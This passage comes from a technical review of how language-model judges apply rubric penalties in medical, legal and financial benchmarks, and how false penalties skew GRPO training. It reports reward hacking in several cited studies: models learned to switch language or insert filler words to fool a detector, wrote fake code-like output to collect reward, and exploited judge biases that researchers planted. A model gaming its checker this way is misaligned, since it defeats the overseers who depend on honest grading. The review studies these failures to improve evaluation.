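However, both clinicians also received some candidates that the panel had rejected, without being told which, and they judged all 13 of these genuine. Between them, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. As Fox and colleagues acknowledge, either nearly all the flags are right or clinicians tend to accept whatever is flagged, and the data can't show which.

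The result may also depend on what the clinician is asked. In another session, the same physician author reviewed ten omissions the panel had refused to count, gave a verdict on eight, and called none of those refusals wrong. A clinician can accept that a note is imperfect and still think the imperfection isn't worth counting.

The two studies also asked physicians to do different things. Afrasyab's physicians rated whole answers without being told of a possible fault, while the clinicians in the census saw a specific alleged error, along with the note and the transcript. Many of the alleged errors were easy to check, such as a physical examination recorded for a telephone call, whereas deciding whether an answer is too confident for the available evidence is a matter of judgment.

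The panel's strictness is another reason for the high precision. For 1,295 of the candidates, Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model upheld 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Clinicians thought all 13 rejected candidates were genuine, so the strict panel may well miss many faults that clinicians would consider real. Those 13 came from rejections that the panel had rated important, so they don't show how common such misses are.

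Severity was less clear-cut. In the census, 476 of the 617 graded findings are rated critical, meaning the error could plausibly change a patient's care. The physician author regraded the 20 upheld findings, giving 16 the same grade and the other four a more serious one. The independent clinician's grades tended to be less serious than those in the census. Clinicians who agree that a fault is real could still want quite different penalties for it.

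### How NOHARM checks for harmful advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents NOHARM, a benchmark in which physicians decide in advance which advice is harmful. Its 100 cases are based on real requests from primary-care doctors to specialists. It lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take, each rated from 1 to 9 by three physicians. An answer is at fault if it recommends an action rated 1 to 3, which works like a penalty item, or omits one rated 7 to 9, which works like a required item.

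The judge only has to match the advice in an answer to the list. One model extracts the recommended actions and matches them, and a second corrects the result. This is like applying the criterion "Recommends antibiotics", and it requires much less medical judgment than deciding whether an answer is overconfident. The physicians' ratings were also fairly consistent. All three ratings were within two points of each other on 95.5% of the actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate.

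Wu and colleagues validated the matching against 1,410 labels from three physicians. Each label records whether an answer addressed an action fully, partly or not at all. The judge's average kappa with the physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for the second step gave 0.816 and 0.801. (This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.36 for HealthBench.)

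These are impressive results, but the kappa pools appropriate and harmful actions, so it could hide a weaker performance on the harmful ones.

Wu and colleagues found that the judge often treats an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it. This leads the judge to report false omissions of appropriate actions, and the same literal reading would make it miss harmful ones. For example, if amoxicillin would be harmful, the judge might not count "many doctors would prescribe amoxicillin" as recommending it. The paper also describes the judge as strict about harmful recommendations, so such misses may be uncommon. If they are common, the benchmark would overstate the share of severe errors that are omissions, which it puts at more than 80%.

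### How many faults physicians have confirmed

Of these, only Afrasyab's study measures both sensitivity and specificity for a single fault in isolation. Its two main sets contain about 172 answers that the physician majority considered safe, and GPT-5.4-nano flagged 72 of them. This shows that a judge's false penalties can far outnumber its correct ones, even when the standard is set by physicians who never saw its verdicts, though Sonnet did not have this problem.

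There is much less evidence on how often judges miss faults. The same two sets contain 14 unsafe answers, and a judge that catches all 14 could still have a true sensitivity as low as 78%. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points would require about 140 answers that physicians had confirmed as faulty. If 6.7% of answers have the fault, physicians would have to grade roughly 2,100 to find that many. Even Afrasyab's enriched set, where the rate is 9.1%, would have to grow to about 1,500 answers, and that would cover only one kind of fault.

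## How judges compare with lawyers and other professionals

In law and finance, language-model judges can agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, but the published figures combine penalties with required items. One legal benchmark reports deductions separately. Its main judge, GPT-5.4, deducted the most points from the answers that were meant to be the best. Either many of those penalties were wrongly applied or those answers contained more faults, and the published data aren't enough to tell which.

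### Thirty legal tasks at three quality levels

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess AI-written answers to 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark compiled by the legal AI company Harvey. The lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. The tasks include revising an indemnification clause in the client's favor and drafting counterarguments to a summary judgment brief. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Some criteria penalize invented content, irrelevant material and other shortcomings.

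Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. For each answer, its prompt set a single target level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", for all six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The model wrote 50 versions at each level for each task. The intended order of the answers comes from these target levels, so it doesn't depend on anyone's grades.

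The lawyers scored answers with the rubric on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others. GPT-5.4 then did both on the same tasks. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. When they used the rubric, they scored it higher only 54.2% of the time, where 50% is chance. GPT-5.4 scored it higher 42.7% of the time with the rubric, so it more often favored the answer meant to be worse.

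### GPT-5.4 deducted more from the better answers

The table shows GPT-5.4's average scores. The totals are the difference between the two columns before them.

| Intended quality | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Excellent answers earned 0.9 points more than intermediate ones but lost 1.1 points more in penalties, so they ended up with the lowest total.

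Yang and colleagues then removed the deductions and counted the tasks in which the higher level had the higher average score, and did the same for the lawyers' scores. Each figure below is a share of the 30 tasks, and guessing would give about 0.50.

| Correct order | GPT-5.4, with deductions | GPT-5.4, without | Lawyers, with deductions | Lawyers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
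| Excellent above good | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Excellent above intermediate | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

With deductions included, none of these results differs clearly from chance after a correction for multiple comparisons, although the 0.23 does before it. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 put excellent above intermediate in 25 of the 30 tasks, which would be very unlikely by chance. Removing the lawyers' deductions raised their count by no more than two tasks in any row.

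Fairly small deductions can have this effect because the required items barely separate the levels. When the lawyers scored excellent and intermediate answers on the same required item, the scores tied in about three-quarters of comparisons. The excellent answer got more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%.

GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 also tended to score the higher-level answers lower. Their rubric scores favored the higher level only 45–47% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In direct comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level answer 89% of the time, so it could tell the levels apart. But Yang and colleagues break down the deductions only for GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether penalties explain the other judges' results.

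### Why the deductions might have grown

Excellent answers were about twice as long as intermediate ones, and each of the possible explanations involves length.

A longer answer contains more faultless passages that a judge can mistake for faults. The scoring method in JudgmentBench strengthens this effect because the judge counts how many times each fault occurs, and the answer loses points each time. On a yes-or-no item, the answer can lose points only once, and at the 2% error rate used earlier, going from thirty such passages to sixty raises the chance of a false penalty from 45% to 70%. When the judge counts occurrences, the expected number of false deductions doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, with no upper limit.

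GPT-5.4 also had only excerpts from each task's documents, whereas the lawyers could open the full files. The judge could therefore mark a correct statement as invented if its source was outside the excerpts, and a more thorough answer probably contains more such statements.

But longer answers may contain more real faults. In the "excellent" setting, Opus was asked to explore second-order effects, engage with exact wording and commit to conclusions, all of which produce more claims that could be wrong. Opus also worked from excerpts, so a demand for completeness might have led it to invent details to fill gaps. Extra analysis can also drift off the subject.

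The size of the increase fits more than one explanation. If deductions had grown in proportion to length, they would have roughly doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8. They rose to 3.0, so excellent answers lost about 20% fewer points per word. This figure is approximate because it combines a median length ratio with average deductions. Better answers might have somewhat fewer real faults per page. Or the judge might give false penalties at a constant rate on some items, while other items, such as a penalty for the wrong format, apply only once regardless of length.

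The lawyers' deductions had little effect on the order, which seems to support false penalties as the explanation. However, Yang and colleagues don't report how many points the lawyers deducted at each level. The lawyers may also have missed faults. They took a median of 4.7 minutes per rubric evaluation, and their instructions allowed them to skim or search long documents. When more than one lawyer happened to score the same answer, agreement was only moderate (0.442).

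The "excellent" answers may also not have been much better than the others. Yang and colleagues tested how much length mattered by rewriting lower-level answers to be longer than the excellent ones, then showing the new pairs to lawyers who had judged the originals. Over 300 matched comparisons, the lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of the original preference above chance was associated with length. That doesn't prove the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal answer often contains more useful analysis, and the rewriting may have changed more than length.

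Still, average length rose with the intended level in all 30 tasks, so a script that ranked the levels by word count would score 1.00 in every row of the table. GPT-5.4 may have improved after the deductions were removed only because longer answers get more points from required items, and some of those points could be false credit. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the deductions were wrong.

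The best-supported conclusion is that GPT-5.4's deductions rise with length. Other judges raise many false alarms on broad faults, so some of the extra deductions are probably wrong, but JudgmentBench doesn't estimate how many.

### How lawyers could settle the question

Lawyers could check a sample of GPT-5.4's deductions against the full documents. Suppose they found that 60% of the points deducted from intermediate answers were justified, an average of 1.14 points per answer. If 60% were also justified for excellent answers, justified deductions would average 1.8 points there, and most of the increase in deductions from intermediate to excellent answers would be justified. If only 38% were justified for excellent answers, justified deductions would again average 1.14 points, and the entire increase would come from false penalties.

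Checking 200 deductions at each level would estimate the share of correct penalties to within about 7 percentage points. The sample should include some invented accusations, because reviewers may accept whatever is flagged, as the clinicians in Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes may have done. It should also include items in which GPT-5.4 found no fault, so that reviewers can look for faults it missed.

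Two easier tests could come first. Yang and colleagues have released the lawyers' rubric scores, so researchers could compare them with GPT-5.4's item by item. This would show which penalties cause the disagreement, but not whether the lawyers or GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. GPT-5.4 could also grade the lengthened lower-level answers with the rubric. If it deducted as much from these as from the excellent answers, length would explain the deductions better than the intended quality level.

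Some developers build rubrics on the assumption that a good criterion favors the stronger model. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) describes a method that generates rubrics automatically and tests each criterion on answers from a strong and a weak model. The method removes a criterion if the strong model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points below the weak model's. This is a sensible way to catch badly written criteria, but if the strong model writes longer answers that contain more irrelevant material, the method could discard an accurate criterion that penalizes such material.

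### Pooled agreement in finance and law

PRBench, the finance and law benchmark, checks its judge in a more conventional way. Two experts graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, and Akyürek and colleagues compared the experts' verdicts with those of three candidate judges.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
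| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

They chose o4-mini because it was cheaper and about as good as GPT-4.1. These are solid results, but they cover required and penalty items together. Macro F1 doesn't separate the two either, since both kinds of item can receive both verdicts. (PRBench also has a 93.9% agreement figure, which is easy to misread. It is the share of criteria that independent experts considered justified, and it says nothing about the judge.)

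PRBench's penalties may be easier to apply than most, because its rubric writers were told to word every criterion as something present in the answer. One task is to explain how to defend a client in New Hampshire who was indicted for recording a police officer. One item in its rubric penalizes mentioning the case *State v. Gerring*, and another penalizes mentioning pretrial defenses such as suppression of evidence. A judge can check both by looking for the words. But an answer that mentioned *Gerring* only to explain why it doesn't apply would also match the item, and a lawyer might reasonably object to the penalty. The disagreement would then come from the rubric rather than from a mistake by the judge.

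LexRubric, the benchmark of Chinese legal questions, has 12,337 items, of which 10,601 are for legal consultations and 1,736 are for exam questions. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of them are penalties. To validate the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 questions. The judge agreed with them on 79.4% of items on average (kappa 0.589). This figure is also pooled. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with each other, so it is hard to know how much better a judge could do.

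Some of LexRubric's penalties require much more judgment than looking for a case name. In one consultation, a woman's friend repeatedly sent her money while he had feelings for her, and later sued to recover it as a loan. The rubric deducts 8 points if an answer accepts without question that the two had agreed on a loan, and 6 if it advises her to admit the loan in exchange for easier terms. An answer could incur the 8-point deduction without using the word "loan", for example by going straight to a repayment plan.

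The judge's instructions could make it miss that fault, because they require it to return "not met" if a match would take several steps of inference or too much interpretation. This helps prevent false credit, but it also means the judge won't penalize an answer that commits a fault by implication.

Chen and colleagues also compared three other judges with Qwen3.6-27B and found that all of them ranked the 18 tested models in almost the same order. But one of them, Kimi K2.6, scored every model about 6 to 13 points lower than Qwen3.6-27B did. The lower scores could come from withheld credit or from extra penalties. Judges can therefore agree on a ranking while differing widely on individual verdicts, and their agreement can't show which judge's penalties are right.

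### Comparisons on individual criteria

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and language models grade legal answers, finds that judges agree best with human graders when the judges have a rubric written for the task. One of the strongest results in the review comes from Legal Research Bench, which uses yes-or-no criteria written by attorneys. On 341 items, judges from three companies agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.64. Nagl notes that this comparison favors the judges, because a majority verdict is steadier than one attorney's verdict.

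Tkachenko and colleagues also report high agreement between their judge and experts. However, their method writes rubrics with only positive weights, and the judge sees the answer and a single criterion without the original question. A judge can check whether an answer cites a particular statute this way, but it would need the question to apply a general penalty such as "Contains irrelevant content", because relevance depends on what the user asked. High agreement on self-contained criteria is therefore weak evidence that a judge would apply broad penalties well.

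### Errors serious enough to fail an answer

Legal examiners sometimes consider a single error so serious that the answer should fail whatever else it gets right, but they disagree about which errors are that serious. The literature Nagl reviews recommends defining such errors before grading begins and penalizing them with either a deduction or a grade lower than the points would give.

In a Polish study described in the review, a language-model judge overlooked errors of this kind. It graded three AI-written judgments from an exam for the country's public-procurement appeals board, using the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

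This is the opposite of GPT-5.4's pattern in JudgmentBench, and it shows how lenient a judge can look when it only adds up credit. But three answers are a very small sample, and nobody tested whether explicit penalties for the fatal errors would have changed the scores. The judge may have been able to detect the errors without giving them more weight than everything else.

When a penalty item names a specific error, the judge only has to decide whether the response contains it. An item such as "Makes a fundamental legal error" also requires the judge to decide whether an error is fundamental, which examiners disagree about.

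Experts may disagree about whether something is an error. In a study of Thai bar exam essays covered in Nagl's review, three examiners split on a grading question that the official rules did not address. Of 26 language-model judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was also defensible. If judges applied penalties the same way, they would tend to penalize less common legal positions, and a measure based on agreement with the majority of experts would count those penalties as correct.

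Under German examination law, if a candidate makes a wrong decision and then reasons consistently from it, the examiner may not penalize the same error again in later steps. Nagl found no study that tested whether automatic graders of legal answers can follow this rule.

Akyürek and colleagues forbid redundant criteria to prevent double penalties, and Chen and colleagues have a similar rule. JudgmentBench's scoring is more prone to double penalties. Its answers end with a summary table, a list of key points or something similar, so a wrong date in the analysis may appear again at the end. A judge that counts both appearances would deduct twice for one mistake, even if it identified the error correctly each time.

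## How a wrong penalty changes a training update

GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so a single false penalty can make training discourage a good answer, even if the judge grades everything else correctly. The lasting effect depends largely on whether such errors are random or correlate with some feature of the answers.

### One false penalty in a group of four

Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about the cold, and none recommends antibiotics. Two answers are complete. The other two never ask about long-term illness, so they miss the +3 item. The normalized rewards are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, with an average of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.125. Each complete answer gets an advantage of +1, and each incomplete answer gets −1.

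Now suppose the judge wrongly reports that answer B recommends antibiotics. B loses 4 of its 12 points.

| Answer | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward after the error | Advantage after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (complete) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.67 |
| B (complete, wrongly penalized) | 1 | +1 | 0.67 | −1 |
| C (incomplete) | 0.75 | −1 | 0.75 | −0.33 |
| D (incomplete) | 0.75 | −1 | 0.75 | −0.33 |

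The error changes all four advantages. Training now pushes against B as hard as it should have pushed against C and D, and it pushes against C and D only a third as hard as it should.

The update also makes all of B less likely, including its list of warning signs as well as its advice against antibiotics. *GDEPO* (2026) explains that GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the same advantage.

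A larger lead partly protects an answer from a false penalty. If C and D had missed the +5 item instead, B would still have scored above them after the penalty, and its advantage would have been −0.24. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar effect when training leaves out randomly chosen criteria. The resulting noise is largest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion and small for answers that beat their group in many ways.

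### Why the weight may not matter

If all four answers are complete and the judge makes no mistakes, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. Suppose one of them then loses *d* to a false penalty. The group average falls by *d*/4, which leaves the penalized answer 3*d*/4 below it. The standard deviation is √3*d*/4, so *d* cancels out:

$$A = -\frac{3d/4}{\sqrt{3}\,d/4} = -\sqrt{3} \approx -1.73$$

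The other three answers get +0.58 each. A −1 penalty for a tangent would produce the same advantages as a −10 penalty for dangerous advice, whether or not the penalties were correct.

If one answer in a group of *G* is penalized and the others score the same, its advantage is −√(*G* − 1), regardless of the penalty's weight. That is −2.65 for eight answers and −3.87 for sixteen. Some developers, including Fan and Yoon, divide by the sample standard deviation, which gives −1.5 for a group of four, also regardless of the weight. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the advantage still depends on the weight.

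Exact ties are common in some datasets. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports that, within groups of eight answers, 5.8% of pairs of medical answers and 20.6% of pairs of science answers had equal rewards. On another science dataset, about 60% of pairs were tied. Between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, got the same verdict for every answer in a group. Those criteria don't affect the differences between answers in an ordinary weighted score, so only the remaining criteria can offset a false penalty.

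If the judge gives every answer in the group the same false penalty, the average falls by the same amount and no advantage changes. A false penalty has the most effect under rules that let one penalty cancel the whole score, because an answer then loses its score even if it was far ahead on required items.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a rubric has five penalty items and the judge's false-penalty rate on each is 5% (a specificity of 95%). If the errors are independent, the share of clean answers that get at least one false penalty is

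$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

A group of eight clean answers has an 87% chance of containing at least one false penalty, even though each verdict is quite reliable.

Small inconsistencies in grading can easily reorder answers. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, the judge graded the same answers three times, and any two runs agreed on about 95% of verdicts. But when two answers received different rewards, their order was the same across runs only 64–78% of the time, depending on the dataset. These figures combine all kinds of rubric item and don't count mistakes that the judge repeats in every run.

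Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, give a formula for the chance that an advantage has the correct sign. For an answer one standard deviation from the group's average,

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR is the variance of the real differences between answers divided by the variance of the judge's errors. If the two variances are equal, about 86% of such answers in a group of eight get the correct sign. If the error variance is four times as large, about 70% do. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so it only approximates the effect of a penalty, which an answer either gets or doesn't.

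A long rubric reduces this noise because independent errors on different criteria partly cancel, but *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that systematic or correlated errors do not average out. For example, a judge that wrongly marks one sentence as three different faults makes three correlated errors.

### The average effect of a penalty item

Let a penalty item have a weight of size *w*. An answer with the fault loses *w* × sensitivity on average, and an answer without it loses *w* × the false-penalty rate. The expected gap between them is

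$$w \times (\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-penalty rate})$$

For the normalized reward, this value is divided by the sum of the absolute weights. On the antibiotics item, a perfect judge produces a gap of 4 points, while a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-penalty rate produces a gap of 3. With the error rates from MA-Bench's small expert sample, the gap would be about 1.9 points.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call the difference in parentheses J and analyze its effect on GRPO when every answer is either right or wrong. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually die out, and random errors mainly change how long this takes. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Their Python programming experiments, which used deliberately corrupted rewards, showed the same boundary at J = 0.

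J becomes negative when reversed flags affect more than half of the judge's verdicts on an item. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, cites one in which negating the rubrics reduced scores from 23.4 to 2.9.

Two judges with the same J can affect training very differently. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the expected difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the reward. The table shows this calculation for a fault that occurs in 5% of answers and is the only difference between them.

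| Judge | Sensitivity | False-penalty rate | J | Expected difference in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 4.6 |
| Misses faults | 55% | 0% | 0.55 | 3.4 |
| Gives false penalties | 100% | 45% | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The last row resembles GPT-5.4-nano's results on Afrasyab's enriched set of medical answers. Most answers in the group are clean, and almost half of those receive false penalties. Missed faults affect only a few answers, so they add much less noise.

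The programming experiments gave the opposite result. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a J of 0.3, scores reached 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of incorrect ones, compared with 20.8 without errors. But most programs in those experiments were probably wrong, since scores were low even without reward errors. Errors on the more common kind of answer add more noise. When penalties are for rare faults, most answers are clean, so errors on clean answers add more noise.

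### Reward gain imbalance

Judging accuracy also changes how much a penalty counts relative to the other items. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score when an answer satisfies it minus the average when an answer doesn't. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain equals J. A criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times its gain.

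Suppose the gain is 0.9 on the +3 item and 0.5 on the −4 item. Their effective weights are then 2.7 and 2.0, so asking about long-term illness counts for more than avoiding antibiotics, although the rubric's author intended the reverse. Broad penalties such as "Contains irrelevant content" are especially likely to lose influence this way, because they are hard for judges to apply.

With Mistral-7B as the judge, yes-or-no gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37. Some of that spread is probably sampling error, because Fan and colleagues estimated each gain from a small group of answers. They also pooled all kinds of criteria.

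Fan and colleagues tried dividing each score by its gain so that every criterion would have its intended influence. They used the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. When the judge gave confidence scores, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. With yes-or-no verdicts, the share changed by less than one percentage point on each dataset.

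The remedy fails because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors. Doubling the antibiotics penalty to −8 would compensate for a gain of 0.5 on average, but each false penalty would then cost 8 points. (Fan and colleagues' own method limits extreme confidence scores, and it did better as a GRPO reward than leaving them unlimited.)

### Errors that follow a feature of the answer

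A judge's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer has the fault, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the answer's length or how frankly it gives advice. Suppose the judge wrongly penalizes 30% of clean frank answers but only 5% of clean hedged answers. On the −4 item, the frank answers lose an average of 1.2 points and the hedged ones lose 0.2. The model can therefore gain an average of one point by hedging, even though neither group of answers has the fault.

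An overall error rate can hide a bias against frank answers. If a fifth of the clean answers are frank, and the judge wrongly penalizes half of those and no others, its false-penalty rate is 10%, which sounds tolerable. Generating more answers averages out random errors, but it makes the advantage of hedging more consistent.

Real judges may produce gaps this large. Afrasyab's cautious prompt lowered the share of answers that GPT-5.4-nano flagged by about 25 percentage points. With a −4 penalty for each flag, the cautious style would raise the average score by about one point, though part of that difference may reflect safer answers.

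The closest training evidence comes from arithmetic tasks. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a checker that rejected correct answers written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. In another test, the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, and the models stopped using it. Both kinds of error delayed learning, but final accuracy was close to that of training with an accurate checker.

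These tests support the idea that a model learns to avoid whatever triggers a false rejection. The models could change language or formatting without getting worse at arithmetic, but a model that avoids frank or detailed advice may become less useful, as models did under Afrasyab's cautious prompt. The tests also gave each answer a single right-or-wrong reward, and Egashira and colleagues leave rubric rewards to future work. The claim that false penalties would teach a model to hedge or write shorter answers is therefore an inference from the arithmetic results and judges' known biases.

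### Which errors the scoring method can absorb

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* includes controlled tests of how different error patterns distort GRPO advantages. The tests flip some of the judge's verdicts, recalculate the advantages, and measure how closely their direction matches that of the originals, with 100% meaning the same direction. When the flips were limited to a fixed 30% of criteria in the medical data, the match for advantages based on a simple count of satisfied criteria was 68.9% at a corruption level of 0.10, 49.7% at 0.20 and 30.6% at 0.30.

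The paper's exam-style statistical model improved the match by 6.0 percentage points over the simple count on the medical data at a corruption level of 0.20. The next table shows the average change at that level for several error patterns with the same expected number of flips.

| Which verdicts the errors affect | Change in match (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 30% of criteria, errors in both directions | +5.1 |
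| Criteria with hedging wording | +1.4 |
| All criteria, lenient errors only | +0.7 |
| All criteria, errors in both directions | −0.8 |
| Longer answers, lenient errors only | −1.2 |

The model helps most when errors are limited to particular criteria, probably because it can give those criteria less influence. Errors tied to length affect many criteria at once, so they can look like a real difference in quality. A badly worded penalty item would therefore be easier to correct for than a judge's bias against long answers.

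That last comparison is an extrapolation, since the length test used lenient errors, whereas false penalties are harsh ones. The tests also pool penalties with required items. They measure how much corrupted verdicts distort single updates, but don't train a model on those verdicts.

### What studies of noisy rewards add

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Their terms are easy to confuse with those for penalty items. They call rejecting a good answer a false negative, which corresponds to a false penalty, and accepting a bad answer a false positive, which corresponds to a missed fault.

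Training can tolerate many random errors. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and it reached 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. At that error rate, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is 0.4, and Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts only slower learning.

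The harm from reward errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single answers. Reversing the rewards for up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 percentage points of the error-free run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Most false penalties probably resemble errors in individual rewards, since they affect only some answers in a group.

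Training doesn't always exploit a judge's weakness. In another study, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, and training exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical.

### How missed faults differ

Suppose one answer to the cold question is complete but recommends antibiotics, and the other three are safe but never ask about long-term illness. The correct rewards are 0.67, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, which give the unsafe answer an advantage of −1.73. If the judge misses the antibiotic recommendation, that answer's reward rises to 1 and its advantage to +1.73. Training then reinforces the whole answer, including the recommendation.

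If all four answers had been complete, missing the fault would have made their rewards equal and every advantage zero. A missed fault doesn't raise the reward by itself, so training makes it more common mainly when it occurs alongside something that does. For example, a longer answer may cover more required items and also contain more irrelevant material.

Even a correct penalty may not stop training from reinforcing a bad answer. *CoRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO reinforces a failed answer whenever it scores above its group's average. A complete answer that recommends antibiotics scores 0.67 after the deduction, still more than the 0.33 given to safe answers that miss both required items.

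In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tests, false acceptances did far more harm than false rejections. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", models learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. A judge that misses a fault seems less likely to cause such a collapse, because it only fails to deduct points, whereas that checker gave full reward for the word alone.

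When a judge reads a penalty too literally, the model has more ways to avoid it by rewording the fault. If "Many doctors would prescribe amoxicillin" scores 4 points more than "Take antibiotics", training could teach the model to disguise the fault.

Missed errors don't always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming tasks whose tests accepted some incorrect code. In one run, close to half of the wrongly granted reward went to programs with real bugs. Yet the share of false acceptances stayed roughly level in two model families and gradually declined in a third. On average, those tests still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones, but a judge that never notices a particular fault can't distinguish answers that have it from answers that don't.

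## What training runs show about penalties

Four studies relevant to penalties have trained models on rubric scores, but none isolates the effect of false penalties. The best-supported finding is that models trained on rubrics that give faults little weight write longer and less accurate answers, even when the judge is good.

### One set of rubrics, two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions from the RubricHub collection. All the rubric weights are positive, so a judge in these runs can wrongly withhold credit but can't give a false penalty.

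Each domain had one run with a weak judge and one with a strong judge. The table shows each judge's errors as shares of all its verdicts on the untrained model's answers. A verdict counts as an error if it differs from the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Training judge | Domain | Wrong "met" | Wrong "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medical | 10.3% | 6.8% |
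| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Medical | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Every 25 training steps, the panel graded the model's answers to 300 test questions in each domain. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected among the items the training judge had started to credit since the previous check. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

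The 65% covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that most of the model's score was undeserved. Real improvements also become rarer late in training, so a judge's ordinary mistakes would make up a growing share of new credits even if the model had learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses.

Other results confirm that the weak judge stopped being useful. On medical questions, the panel's score for the weak-judge model rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which does deduct points for faults, the same model rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 and ended at 0.277, while the strong-judge model ended at 0.316.

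Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic as a match. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

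On penalty items, the same habit of matching on topic could produce false penalties, while crediting implied content could help a judge catch reworded faults. The study can't test either prediction, and its check of the panel against human experts also covered only items with positive weights.

One of its diagnostics might still be useful for penalties because it needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It might also show when false penalties have stopped a model from improving, but nobody has tried it on rubrics with penalty items.

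### What a better judge doesn't fix

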